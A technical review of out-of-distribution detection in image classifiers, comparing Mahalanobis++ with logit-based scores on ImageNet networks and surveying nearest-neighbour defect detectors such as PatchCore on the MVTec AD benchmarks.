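In Dietterich and Guyer's 2022 tests, the maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis score on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. Three years later, in *Mahalanobis++*, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein compared the two scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, and the Mahalanobis score did better on average. When they scaled every feature vector to length 1, it beat the maximum logit on all 44.

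### Results on 44 classifiers

The 44 networks include convolutional networks, such as ResNets and ConvNeXts, and transformers, such as ViT, Swin and EVA02. Their accuracy on ImageNet's test images ranges from 75% to 90%. Some were trained only on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, while others were first trained on much larger datasets.

The novel images come from the five sets that OpenOOD, the standard collection of tests, uses with ImageNet. In version 1.5, two are near-OOD: SSB-hard, which contains the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO, a smaller set checked by hand. The other three are far-OOD: photographs from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and everyday photographs from OpenImages-O.

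The table gives the average FPR95 over the 44 networks (lower is better). The SSB-hard column is calculated from the published averages for NINCO and for the two near-OOD sets combined.

| Score | All five sets | NINCO | SSB-hard | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 58.9% | 72.3% | 44.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% | 69.4% | 45.7% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% | 40.4% |
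| Nearest neighbour, length 1 | 48.9% | 61.5% | 77.5% | 35.1% |
| Gaussian mixture, length 1 | 56.3% | 61.0% | 69.6% | 50.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% | 70.5% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% | 62.9% | 23.0% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best of 16 scores on 30 of the networks. Its advantage also holds when measured by AUROC, where it averaged 0.912 and the maximum logit averaged 0.844.

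The ordinary Mahalanobis score also beats the maximum logit overall, by 6.5 percentage points, but nearly all of that lead comes from the far-OOD sets, which make up three fifths of the average. It is only slightly ahead on NINCO and slightly behind on SSB-hard. So the ordinary distance no longer lagged behind the maximum logit at recognising novel classes, but it was not clearly better.

### Feature vectors of unequal length

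Müller and Hein set out to explain why a more accurate classifier could be worse at detecting outliers. A SwinV2-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, labelled 87.1% of the known images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a ViT with a similar training history. Yet the Mahalanobis score accepted 58.2% of the NINCO outlier images as known with the SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT.

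The Mahalanobis score assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. If the first assumption holds, the vectors of a class should all have nearly the same length. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variances λ_1, …, λ_d along its main directions, the squared length has

mean = ‖μ‖² + Σ λ_i

variance = 2 Σ λ_i² + 4 Σ λ_i μ_i²

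where μ_i is the component of the mean along direction i. The SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each had variance 1 and the class mean had length 10, the squared lengths would average 1,124 with a standard deviation of about 49. The lengths themselves would then be about 33.5, give or take 0.7.

The SwinV2-B's lengths varied far more than a Gaussian fit predicts, both within and between classes. Their distributions also had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian. The ViT's lengths roughly matched the prediction.

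The second assumption failed too. To test it, Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions and averaged the squared relative difference, which was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots give typical differences from the shared variance of about half in the SwinV2-B and about a fifth in the ViT.

In the SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors therefore got high novelty scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether the images were known or novel. Shrinking the vectors of novel images made them all pass as known, while doubling the length of those vectors let the score detect every novel image.

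Even a vector of zeros passed as known. This can happen because, as in the typicality example, few members of a high-dimensional class lie near its mean. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of training images from their own class means always equals the number of features, here 1,024. The squared distance of the zero vector from a class mean μ_k is μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k. If this is below 1,024 for even one class, the zero vector scores as more familiar than an average training image.

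This explains a known weakness of the Mahalanobis score. NINCO includes 17 sets of very simple synthetic images, such as black or single-colour ones, that any detector ought to reject. These images often activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short. With the SwinV2-B, the score accepted at least 10% of the images in ten of the 17 sets.

### Scaling every vector to length 1

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length:

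ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Without changing the network, it computes the class means and the shared covariance matrix from the scaled training vectors, then scales each new image's vector before measuring its distance.

Suppose a known class has two features, with mean (10, 0) and variances of 9 and 1. A detector that accepts 95% of this class allows squared distances up to about 6. A novel image at (10, 3) has a squared distance of 9, so the detector flags it. Another novel image, at (5, 1.5), has a feature vector with the same direction but half the length. Its squared distance is 25/9 + 2.25, or about 5, so the detector accepts it. After scaling to unit length, both vectors become (0.96, 0.29) and must get the same score.

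Scaling also made the assumptions more realistic. In SwinV2-B, the measure of unequal class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the features came closer to a Gaussian. When the threshold accepted 95% of known images, the rejected 5% came from 728 classes, up from 634 before scaling. Random rejections would come from about 920 classes, so some classes still look more unusual than they should.

FPR95 on NINCO dropped from 58.2% to 31.3% for the SwinV2-B. The largest change was in a ResNet50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, where scaling raised the ordinary Mahalanobis score's average AUROC from 0.529, about as bad as in the 2022 tests, to 0.892.

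Scaling lowered the average FPR95 on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with a recipe called augreg, whose vector lengths were already well behaved. On the larger one, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third exception was an ordinary ResNet50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Many networks stopped failing on the simple synthetic images, including the SwinV2-B, which went from ten failed sets to zero. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet still failed 15 of the 17 sets, down from 16, and a DeiT3-B transformer went from 14 failures to 15. Short vectors therefore can't be the only reason for these failures.

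### Longer vectors for novel images

Müller and Hein found that novel images don't in general have short feature vectors, although earlier work had found that they did and took this as support for the familiarity hypothesis. In many of the networks they examined, both with and without extra pretraining, NINCO images tended to have longer feature vectors than known ImageNet images. Only the synthetic images usually had short vectors. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier finding mostly to the use of simple networks trained for far longer than usual.

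This is consistent with the account of why scaling helps. Even if novel vectors are longer on average, some are short, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score misses those. Many of the NINCO images it missed with SwinV2-B had fairly short vectors.

The finding is a bigger problem for the 2022 account, in which novel images gather near the centre of feature space, than for the hypothesis. A novel image can lack the features that support its predicted class but strongly activate others. Its logits would then be low, consistent with the hypothesis, but its feature vector would be unusual enough that an outlier detector could find it.

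Longer vectors could also explain why logit scores did worse on some of these networks. Stretching a feature vector raises its largest logit if that logit is positive, so a novel image with a long vector can score as familiar under the maximum logit. On the ResNet50 trained in the ordinary way, FPR95 was 72.0% for the maximum softmax probability, 75.8% for the maximum logit and 95.9% for the energy score. The softmax probability beat the maximum logit on 11 of the 44 networks, although the maximum logit had done better on every dataset in 2022.

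Nobody tested whether length was the cause, and training methods are another possible explanation. For instance, mixup made the maximum logit perform worse than the softmax probability in tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Scaling and covariance together

The nearest-neighbour detector in the table also scales its vectors to length 1, then measures the distance to the 1,000th nearest training vector. Its overall average is only level with that of the maximum logit, so scaling alone is not enough to make a distance detector work well.

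Müller and Hein also tested the cosine similarity between an image's features and one vector per class, which ignores the features' length and doesn't use a covariance matrix. Averaged over their 44 results, it accepts 53.1% of NINCO images. The ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses a covariance matrix but doesn't scale the features, accepts 53.8%. Mahalanobis++, which scales the features and uses a covariance matrix, accepts 42.9%.

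Without a covariance matrix, a distance score can miss a small but informative deviation among many ordinary ones. The Gaussian mixture is a more flexible model of the features, describing the scaled training vectors with several bell curves, but its average FPR95 was higher (worse) than that of any logit score. Its AUROC of 0.862 was above the maximum logit's 0.844 but below the ordinary Mahalanobis score's 0.891.

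One likely reason is that a separate covariance matrix for each class is hard to estimate. With 2,048 features, each matrix has about two million distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. The mixture did worst on the ResNets, which have that many features, and its FPR95 on them averaged 82%.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues had proposed a different repair in 2021. Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one extra Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian:

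R(z) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

Here μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The second term measures how unusual an image is compared with known images in general, so the difference measures how badly the image fits its nearest class in particular.

The subtraction removes any feature that doesn't help to distinguish the classes. In the first section's toy network, the third feature responds to the background and has the same mean and variance in both classes. It contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels out. The scores are then:

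| Image | z | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known object | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.9 |
| Known object, odd background | (4, 0, 1) | 25 | −0.9 |
| First novel object | (1, 1, 0) | 10 | 8 |
| Second novel object | (4, 0, 3) | 225 | −0.9 |

The relative distance is no longer affected by the odd background and easily detects the first novel object. But it misses the second, as the maximum logit did.

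The same thing happens in real networks. After the features are rescaled by Σ, the means of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions, and everything outside those directions cancels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in a ResNet50 trained on it, the relative distance doesn't depend on at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions.

We expect this to help with novel classes that resemble known ones and to hurt when the novelty shows up elsewhere. On the ordinary ResNet50, the relative distance lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 61.2%. Over all 44 networks, the near-OOD average fell from 62.5% to 58.8%, and the far-OOD average rose from 29.1% to 30.5%.

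Subtracting the second term brought little benefit once the features were scaled to length 1. The relative version of Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted 43.2% of NINCO images, compared with 42.9% without the subtraction. It did worse on the far-OOD sets, accepting 29.3% of images compared with 23.0%.

### Known objects among the novel images

Most of the OpenOOD sets contain some images of known classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. If 10% of the supposedly novel images showed known classes, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those known-class images and get an FPR95 of about 9.5%.

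Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein made NINCO in 2023 to avoid this problem, inspecting the images and removing any that showed known objects. On this cleaner set, Mahalanobis++'s lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis score grew from 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points. Mahalanobis++ also beat the maximum logit on every network except the ResNet50 trained with contrastive learning.

Mahalanobis++ does less well on SSB-hard. Müller and Hein list results for each set of novel images with three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and Mahalanobis++ wasn't the best score on SSB-hard with any of them. GEN is another score computed from the softmax probabilities.

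| Score | ConvNeXtV2-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 51.1% | 52.6% | 67.2% |
| Energy | 47.8% | 47.8% | 65.2% |
| GEN | 52.3% | 57.0% | 61.5% |
| NECO | 45.9% | 48.7% | 64.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 46.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

On the SwinV2-B, scaling improved the distance by almost 20 points but left it 14 points behind the energy score. Even in the best result in the table, the detector accepts 46% of the novel images.

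### Novel classes in the pretraining data

The three networks in this table may already have been trained on some of the "novel" classes. SSB-hard takes those classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger edition of ImageNet, and pretraining on that dataset includes labelled images of many of them. The same problem affected Vaze and colleagues' vision transformer and some of the networks in Li and colleagues' tests.

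Cleaning the test images doesn't help with this, because a network could also have learned about NINCO's novel classes from a larger collection.

If pretraining gave distances an unfair advantage, Mahalanobis++ should lose its lead on networks that trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Eighteen of the 44 networks fit that description, and there the lead is actually larger:

| Networks | Max logit, all sets | Mahalanobis++, all sets | Max logit, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis++, SSB-hard |
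|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained only on ImageNet | 61.7% | 42.3% | 80% | 70% |
| 26 with extra training data | 40.2% | 29.8% | 61% | 58% |

On SSB-hard, the maximum logit beat Mahalanobis++ on only seven networks, and one of those margins was small enough to be due to rounding. Six of the seven networks had been trained on extra data.

SwinV2-B shows this most clearly because the 44 networks include a version of it without extra pretraining. On that version, the energy score accepted about 83% of SSB-hard images and Mahalanobis++ about 67%. With pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the energy score's rate fell by about 35 points and that of Mahalanobis++ by only 5, so the energy score became the better detector on these images.

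Adding 80 auxiliary classes in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment similarly helped the maximum logit much more than the Mahalanobis score. A network that has learned what a novel class looks like may be less likely to give images of that class a high logit for a known class.

However, the same pretraining also improved the SwinV2-B's energy score by 34 points on NINCO. The gain could therefore come from better features in general rather than from pretraining on the SSB-hard classes. The two versions also differ in image size and accuracy. A clean test would pretrain two identical networks on ImageNet-21K, with the novel classes removed from one network's training data.

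Either way, the figures for the 26 networks are probably too optimistic for anyone looking for truly new classes. A biologist searching for undescribed species, for example, can't have a network already trained on labelled photographs of them.

### Later tests on other encoders

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared scores on 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The transformers include versions of CLIP, and BEiTv2 and EVA02, which first learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Averaged over the same five sets of novel images, FPR95 was 53.0% for the maximum logit, 40.1% for the nearest neighbour, 37.2% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 36.0% for Mahalanobis++.

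Distances thus also outperform logits on encoders with self-supervised and vision-language pretraining, although further training on ImageNet may have changed these encoders' features. Scaling mattered much less here, and it worsened detection on a large ViT, raising FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%.

Janiak and his co-authors therefore treat the amount of scaling as adjustable:

z_β = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 scales it to length 1. Values in between reduce the differences in length, and negative values increase them. The best β varied widely with the network and the novel images, and was sometimes negative.

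Novel images aren't available in advance for choosing β, so Janiak and colleagues choose it using known images alone. For each β, they estimate how many directions the data vary in around a typical point, then multiply this by a measure of how quickly the variances within classes fall off from the largest direction to the smallest. They plot the product against β and pick the most pronounced turning point. This lowered the average FPR95 from 36.0% with unit length to 35.3%, so unit length is only slightly worse on average, even though it is rarely the ideal choice.

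Yang and colleagues also included Mahalanobis++ in their *CORE* tests. It had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on all five of their networks, averaging 0.836 against 0.810, but a worse FPR95 on both transformers. On the ViT, it accepted 63.6% of novel images, compared with 61.0% for the maximum logit. The small number of training images available to the detectors may have limited the performance of Mahalanobis++.

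The result has limits on small networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a small convolutional network that they trained from scratch on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They grouped the novel datasets by similarity to the known images and used rank tests to find the group of best scores at each level of similarity.

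On the datasets most similar to the training data, the energy score and the maximum logit were most often in the best group. Scores based on the geometry of the features replaced them as the novel images became more different. Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons, but rarely enough to reach the best group. On 47 ImageNet models, however, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the comparisons, more than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%.

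A possible explanation is that the class weights in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's VGG-13 networks pointed almost exactly along the class means. Comparing an image with the class means then gives much the same information as its logits, so a distance score can add less. In their fine-tuned transformers, the weights and means were far less aligned. They found that such measurements could predict which scores would do well when moving from VGG-13 to a ResNet18. On the ImageNet models, however, the scores predicted to do well were no better than a random selection of the same size.

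*MahaVar* (2026) modifies Mahalanobis++ to score an image by how much its Mahalanobis distances to the class means vary. A known image should be close to one mean and far from the rest, while a novel image may be at similar distances from many.

### Why the 2022 results were so different

The choice of novel images accounts for part of the change. Dietterich and Guyer tested only held-out classes, while most of the later averages include textures and other foreign images. On the same 44 networks, the ordinary Mahalanobis score beats the maximum logit by 11 points on the far-OOD sets and loses by 2 on SSB-hard. But this loss is much smaller than the 2022 gap on the hard ImageNet classes, where the AUROCs were 0.515 and 0.732.

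How a network was trained seems to matter more than its size or design. Both Müller and Hein and Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the two comparisons came out in opposite ways:

| AUROC on a ResNet50 | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CORE* tests | 0.822 | 0.636 | 0.825 |
| *Mahalanobis++* tests | 0.733 | 0.865 | 0.875 |

The novel images and the amount of reference data also differed, so the training recipe may not explain the whole reversal. In both cases, Mahalanobis++ did at least as well as the maximum logit, while the performance of the other two scores varied widely.

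A distance detector can beat the maximum logit without extra pretraining or a large network. On the 18 networks trained only on ImageNet, the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 50.9%, well below the maximum logit's 61.7%. On a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.872 for the maximum logit, although the novel images in that test came from other datasets.

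When two methods perform similarly, the choice of measure can decide which one ranks higher. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis++ had the better AUROC, at 0.917 against 0.910, but the worse FPR95, at 46% against 40%. The choice of measure can't explain the 2022 gap, because that gap was far too large and later results reverse it on the same measure, AUROC.

Scaling might have rescued the Mahalanobis score in 2022, but this remains a conjecture. The novel images in those tests had weak activations, and images with short feature vectors look known under the ordinary score. Scaling did turn a useless distance into a good one on the ResNet50 trained with contrastive learning. But none of these papers scales the features of the DenseNet and ResNet34 that Dietterich and Guyer used, or tests them on the same held-out classes. The VGG-13 results suggest that scaling might have helped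 those networks without putting the distance ahead of the logits.

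## Nearest-neighbour detection of defects in factory images

A factory can easily photograph flawless products but can't anticipate every way a product might be damaged. Many inspection systems therefore learn only from flawless images and flag whatever looks different. Outlier detectors on deep features already did this well in 2022, when Dietterich and Guyer wrote that outlier detection had not worked well in deep learning.

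The standard test, MVTec AD from the software company MVTec, covers fifteen categories of objects and textures, such as bottles, screws and carpet. Each category has a training set of flawless images and a test set of flawless and defective ones. Pixel-level annotations mark every defect.

This task has no natural logit score. A detector usually learns from images of one product, so there is only one class, and softmax gives every image a probability of e^ℓ / e^ℓ = 1. An engineer could train a classifier to tell the fifteen categories apart, but it could do this without learning to distinguish broken bottles from intact ones. None of the experiments below includes a logit score, so they can't show which of the two kinds of detector is better.

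### How PatchCore works

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which uses a WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50. The network has learned to classify ImageNet photographs and gets no further training. Each of its four blocks of layers outputs a grid of feature vectors, coarser than the grid before it. PatchCore uses the grids from blocks 2 and 3.

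For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, block 2 gives a grid of 28 by 28 vectors, each describing one patch of the image. PatchCore averages each vector with its eight neighbours, which adds some context and reduces the effect of small shifts. It does the same with block 3, enlarges that grid to 28 by 28, and combines the two grids into one set of 784 patch vectors.

PatchCore collects the patch vectors of all the training images in a memory bank M. A category with 200 to 300 images produces some 200,000 of them, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). Many are nearly identical, so PatchCore keeps only a subset C, for example 1% or 10%. The ideal subset would minimise

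max over m in M of ( min over n in C of ‖m − n‖ )

which is the largest distance from any vector in the full bank to the nearest one kept. Finding that subset exactly would take too long. PatchCore approximates it by repeatedly adding the vector that is farthest from all those it has already kept.

A random subset could miss rare but normal details. If a printed logo accounts for 200 of the 200,000 vectors, a random 1% would contain none of them about 13% of the time, and the detector might then flag the logo on every product. The greedy method is likely to keep at least one logo vector because the logo looks unlike everything else.

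To score a new image, PatchCore finds the distance from each of its patch vectors p to the nearest stored vector and takes the largest:

A(x) = max over p of ( min over n in C of ‖p − n‖ )

A single strange patch is therefore enough to flag the product, and a map of the patch distances shows where the defect is.

PatchCore then adjusts the score using a few stored vectors around the nearest one. If three of these vectors all lie at distance 2 from the strange patch, the score drops from 2 to 1.33. If one lies at distance 2 and the other two at distance 5, the score drops only to 1.95, because even the closest match is rare among flawless products. Local Outlier Factor, by contrast, gives lower scores to points whose neighbours are far apart.

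### Results on MVTec AD

Roth and colleagues compared PatchCore with earlier detectors that also use pretrained features. SPADE detects defective images by nearest-neighbour distance, but with a single vector per image, averaged over the network's last grid. PaDiM fits a separate Mahalanobis distance at each position in the image. The AUROCs are averages over the fifteen categories:

| Detector | AUROC |
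|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.855 |
| PaDiM | 0.953 |
| Mahalanobis distance on whole images | 0.958 |
| PatchCore, 25% of the memory bank | 0.991 |
| PatchCore, 1% of the memory bank | 0.990 |
| PatchCore, 1%, three networks and larger images | 0.996 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which did poorly in Dietterich and Guyer's tests on novel classes, works well here.

With the best threshold, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, raising 19 false alarms and missing 23 defects. Roth and colleagues chose that threshold using the labels of the test images, which a factory would not have, so the error rate in use would probably be higher. However, some of the false alarms were on images that people could also have labelled defective.

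PatchCore scored an AUROC of 0.988 in the tests of *A Comprehensive Library* (2025), so later methods had little left to gain. INP-Former, published in 2025, extracts a few normal patterns from each image, uses them to rebuild the image's features, and flags the regions where the reconstruction fails. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained it and got an AUROC of 0.997 with one model for all fifteen categories.

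Such scores may not carry over to a production line. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that popular datasets typically come from controlled laboratories with artificially made defects, and that new methods often do much worse in production.

### MVTec AD 2

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, responded to the bunching of top scores near the maximum with eight harder categories. These include transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even without defects, and extremely small defects. MVTec keeps the answers secret for two of the three test sets, one with regular lighting and one with the same scenes under varied lighting.

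INP-Former did far worse on the public test set, where its image AUROC was 0.634 with the default settings. Most published results on the secret sets instead measure how well a method locates defects. AU-PRO averages the share of each defect that the method finds, over thresholds that wrongly flag at most a set share of normal pixels, here 5%. F1 uses a single threshold and combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that are defective, with recall, the share of defective pixels that the method flags.

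In the table, the first figure is for regular lighting and the second for varied lighting. The AU-PRO figures for PatchCore and EfficientAD, another detector, are for images of 512 by 512 pixels, while those for INP-Former are for smaller images.

| Method | F1 | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% / 3.4% | 41.9% / 35.8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% / 8.0% | 40.0% / 25.3% |
| INP-Former, one pattern per image | – | 37.1% / 34.0% |
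| ISVL, best 2025 competition entry | 53.8% / 51.4% | – |
| SuperADD | 57.4% / 54.4% | – |

PatchCore has a very low F1 but a slightly higher AU-PRO than EfficientAD. F1 is very sensitive to false alarms when defects are small. If defects cover 0.5% of the pixels, a method that finds every defective pixel but also flags 5% of the normal ones has an F1 of only 17%. PatchCore's low F1 may therefore come largely from its threshold.

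SuperADD (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) is also a nearest-neighbour detector. It replaces PatchCore's network with DINOv3, a much larger transformer, cuts each image into large overlapping tiles, varies the brightness of the training images and cleans up the resulting defect maps. It beat ISVL, which builds largely on INP-Former and, unlike SuperADD, requires training. Because SuperADD made all these changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much DINOv3 contributed.

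They set the threshold using only flawless images. They hold back an eighth of the training images, take the 95th percentile of those images' patch distances, and multiply it by a constant. As Dietterich had noted, limiting false alarms doesn't require examples of novelty.

SuperADD often fails to detect missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents that should be in a vial. This is likely because each patch of an empty vial resembles some patch of a flawless image, such as bare glass or background. A detector that scores patches one at a time can't easily tell that something should have been there. SuperADD also often overlooks very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal.

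### How much normal images vary

Flawless products of one type look much alike, whereas a known class such as "dog" includes many breeds, poses and backgrounds. A small memory bank can therefore cover most of a product's normal appearance. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.841 on MVTec AD with one training image per category, 0.910 with five, and 0.977 with 50, which is about a fifth of the usual number.

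Detection can get much worse when items vary more. *Kaputt* (2025), a large dataset for visual defect detection, includes many kinds of items in many poses, and no anomaly detector tested on it exceeded an AUROC of 0.570. The detectors also had few flawless images of each item, so variation may not be the only cause.

Nearest-neighbour detection can work even when flawless items vary considerably. In a collection of magnetic tiles where the flawless tiles vary about as much as the defective ones, PatchCore scored 0.979, compared with 0.800 for an earlier nearest-neighbour detector.

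### Small defects in large images

A scratch may change only a few patches. If it moves 4 of an image's 784 patch vectors by 10 units each, in the same direction, the average vector moves by only about 0.05. Averaging lets the unaffected patches mask the scratch, just as irrelevant features mask an outlier in a table. Taking the maximum over patches keeps the full deviation.

PatchCore's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, support keeping the patches small. The AUROC fell to 0.976 when Roth and colleagues used only every second row and column of the grid, and to 0.968 when they used every third. Averaging each vector over an area larger than 3 by 3 also made detection worse.

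Unlike a defect, a novel class may not contain any unusual patches. An undescribed moth may have the same scales, legs and antennae as known species and differ only in the arrangement of its wing markings, so each of its patches could have a close match in the memory bank.

### Which layers to use

Roth and colleagues avoid the last block because its grid is too coarse to preserve small details and its features are specialised for ImageNet classification. Middle layers keep more of the local texture, where a scratch or a burn shows up.

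Their own ablation covers only the first three blocks. Block 2 worked well alone and somewhat better with block 3. In a larger network, adding block 1 to blocks 2 and 3 lowered the image AUROC from 0.994 to 0.992 but raised AU-PRO from 94.4% to 95.0%, so the best choice of blocks depends slightly on whether the aim is to detect defects or locate them.

*Subspace-Guided Feature Reconstruction for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization* (2023) tested the last block, block 4, on the same type of network with a different detector that also uses a memory bank. Block 4 located defects clearly worse than the earlier blocks. The advantage of middle layers in locating defects is therefore well supported for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

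The choice of layer seems to matter less with newer transformers. *AnomalyDINO* (2024), a nearest-neighbour detector that uses DINOv2, describes choosing and combining layers as unnecessary with this encoder. SuperADD uses four layers spread evenly through its network, including the deepest. These transformers keep the same number of patches at every layer, so, unlike a ResNet, they don't lose resolution in their deep layers. In *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), however, relying more on deep layers still made defects slightly harder to locate.

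The middle layers may also be wrong for other kinds of images. Roth and colleagues switched to blocks 3 and 4 to find unusual behaviour in videos of pedestrians, because such scenes resemble ImageNet photographs more closely than factory images do. PatchCore slightly outperformed earlier methods on these videos, but they did not report testing the middle layers on them.

### What the encoder was trained on

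PatchCore's encoder learned from 1,000 varied classes, while some of Garrepalli's encoders learned to separate only six. That broader training did not lead PatchCore's encoder to discard features just because they don't help distinguish one flawless bottle from another. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) attributes the success of nearest neighbours to pretrained features that keep similar images close together, and reports that ImageNet features also worked on aerial and microscope images.

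The evidence on how much pretraining matters is less clear. PatchCore's AUROC varied only from 0.986 to 0.991 across five convolutional network designs, but all five networks had trained on ImageNet. GeoTrans, which learns by predicting how an image has been transformed, scored only 0.672 on MVTec AD. It differs from PatchCore in much more than its training data, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining.

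More pretraining data doesn't always help either. The flow-based detector *MATCH* (2026) did about as well or better with a WideResNet than with a small DINOv3 model trained on far more data. However, DINOv2 was the best of the encoders tested in *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model*.

A broadly trained encoder still needs flawless images of the product being inspected. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained an INP-Former model on another collection of factory images and applied it unchanged to MVTec AD. Its AUROC was only 0.692, even with DINOv2 as its encoder. Training about 5% of the model's parameters on MVTec AD's flawless images raised the AUROC to 0.982.
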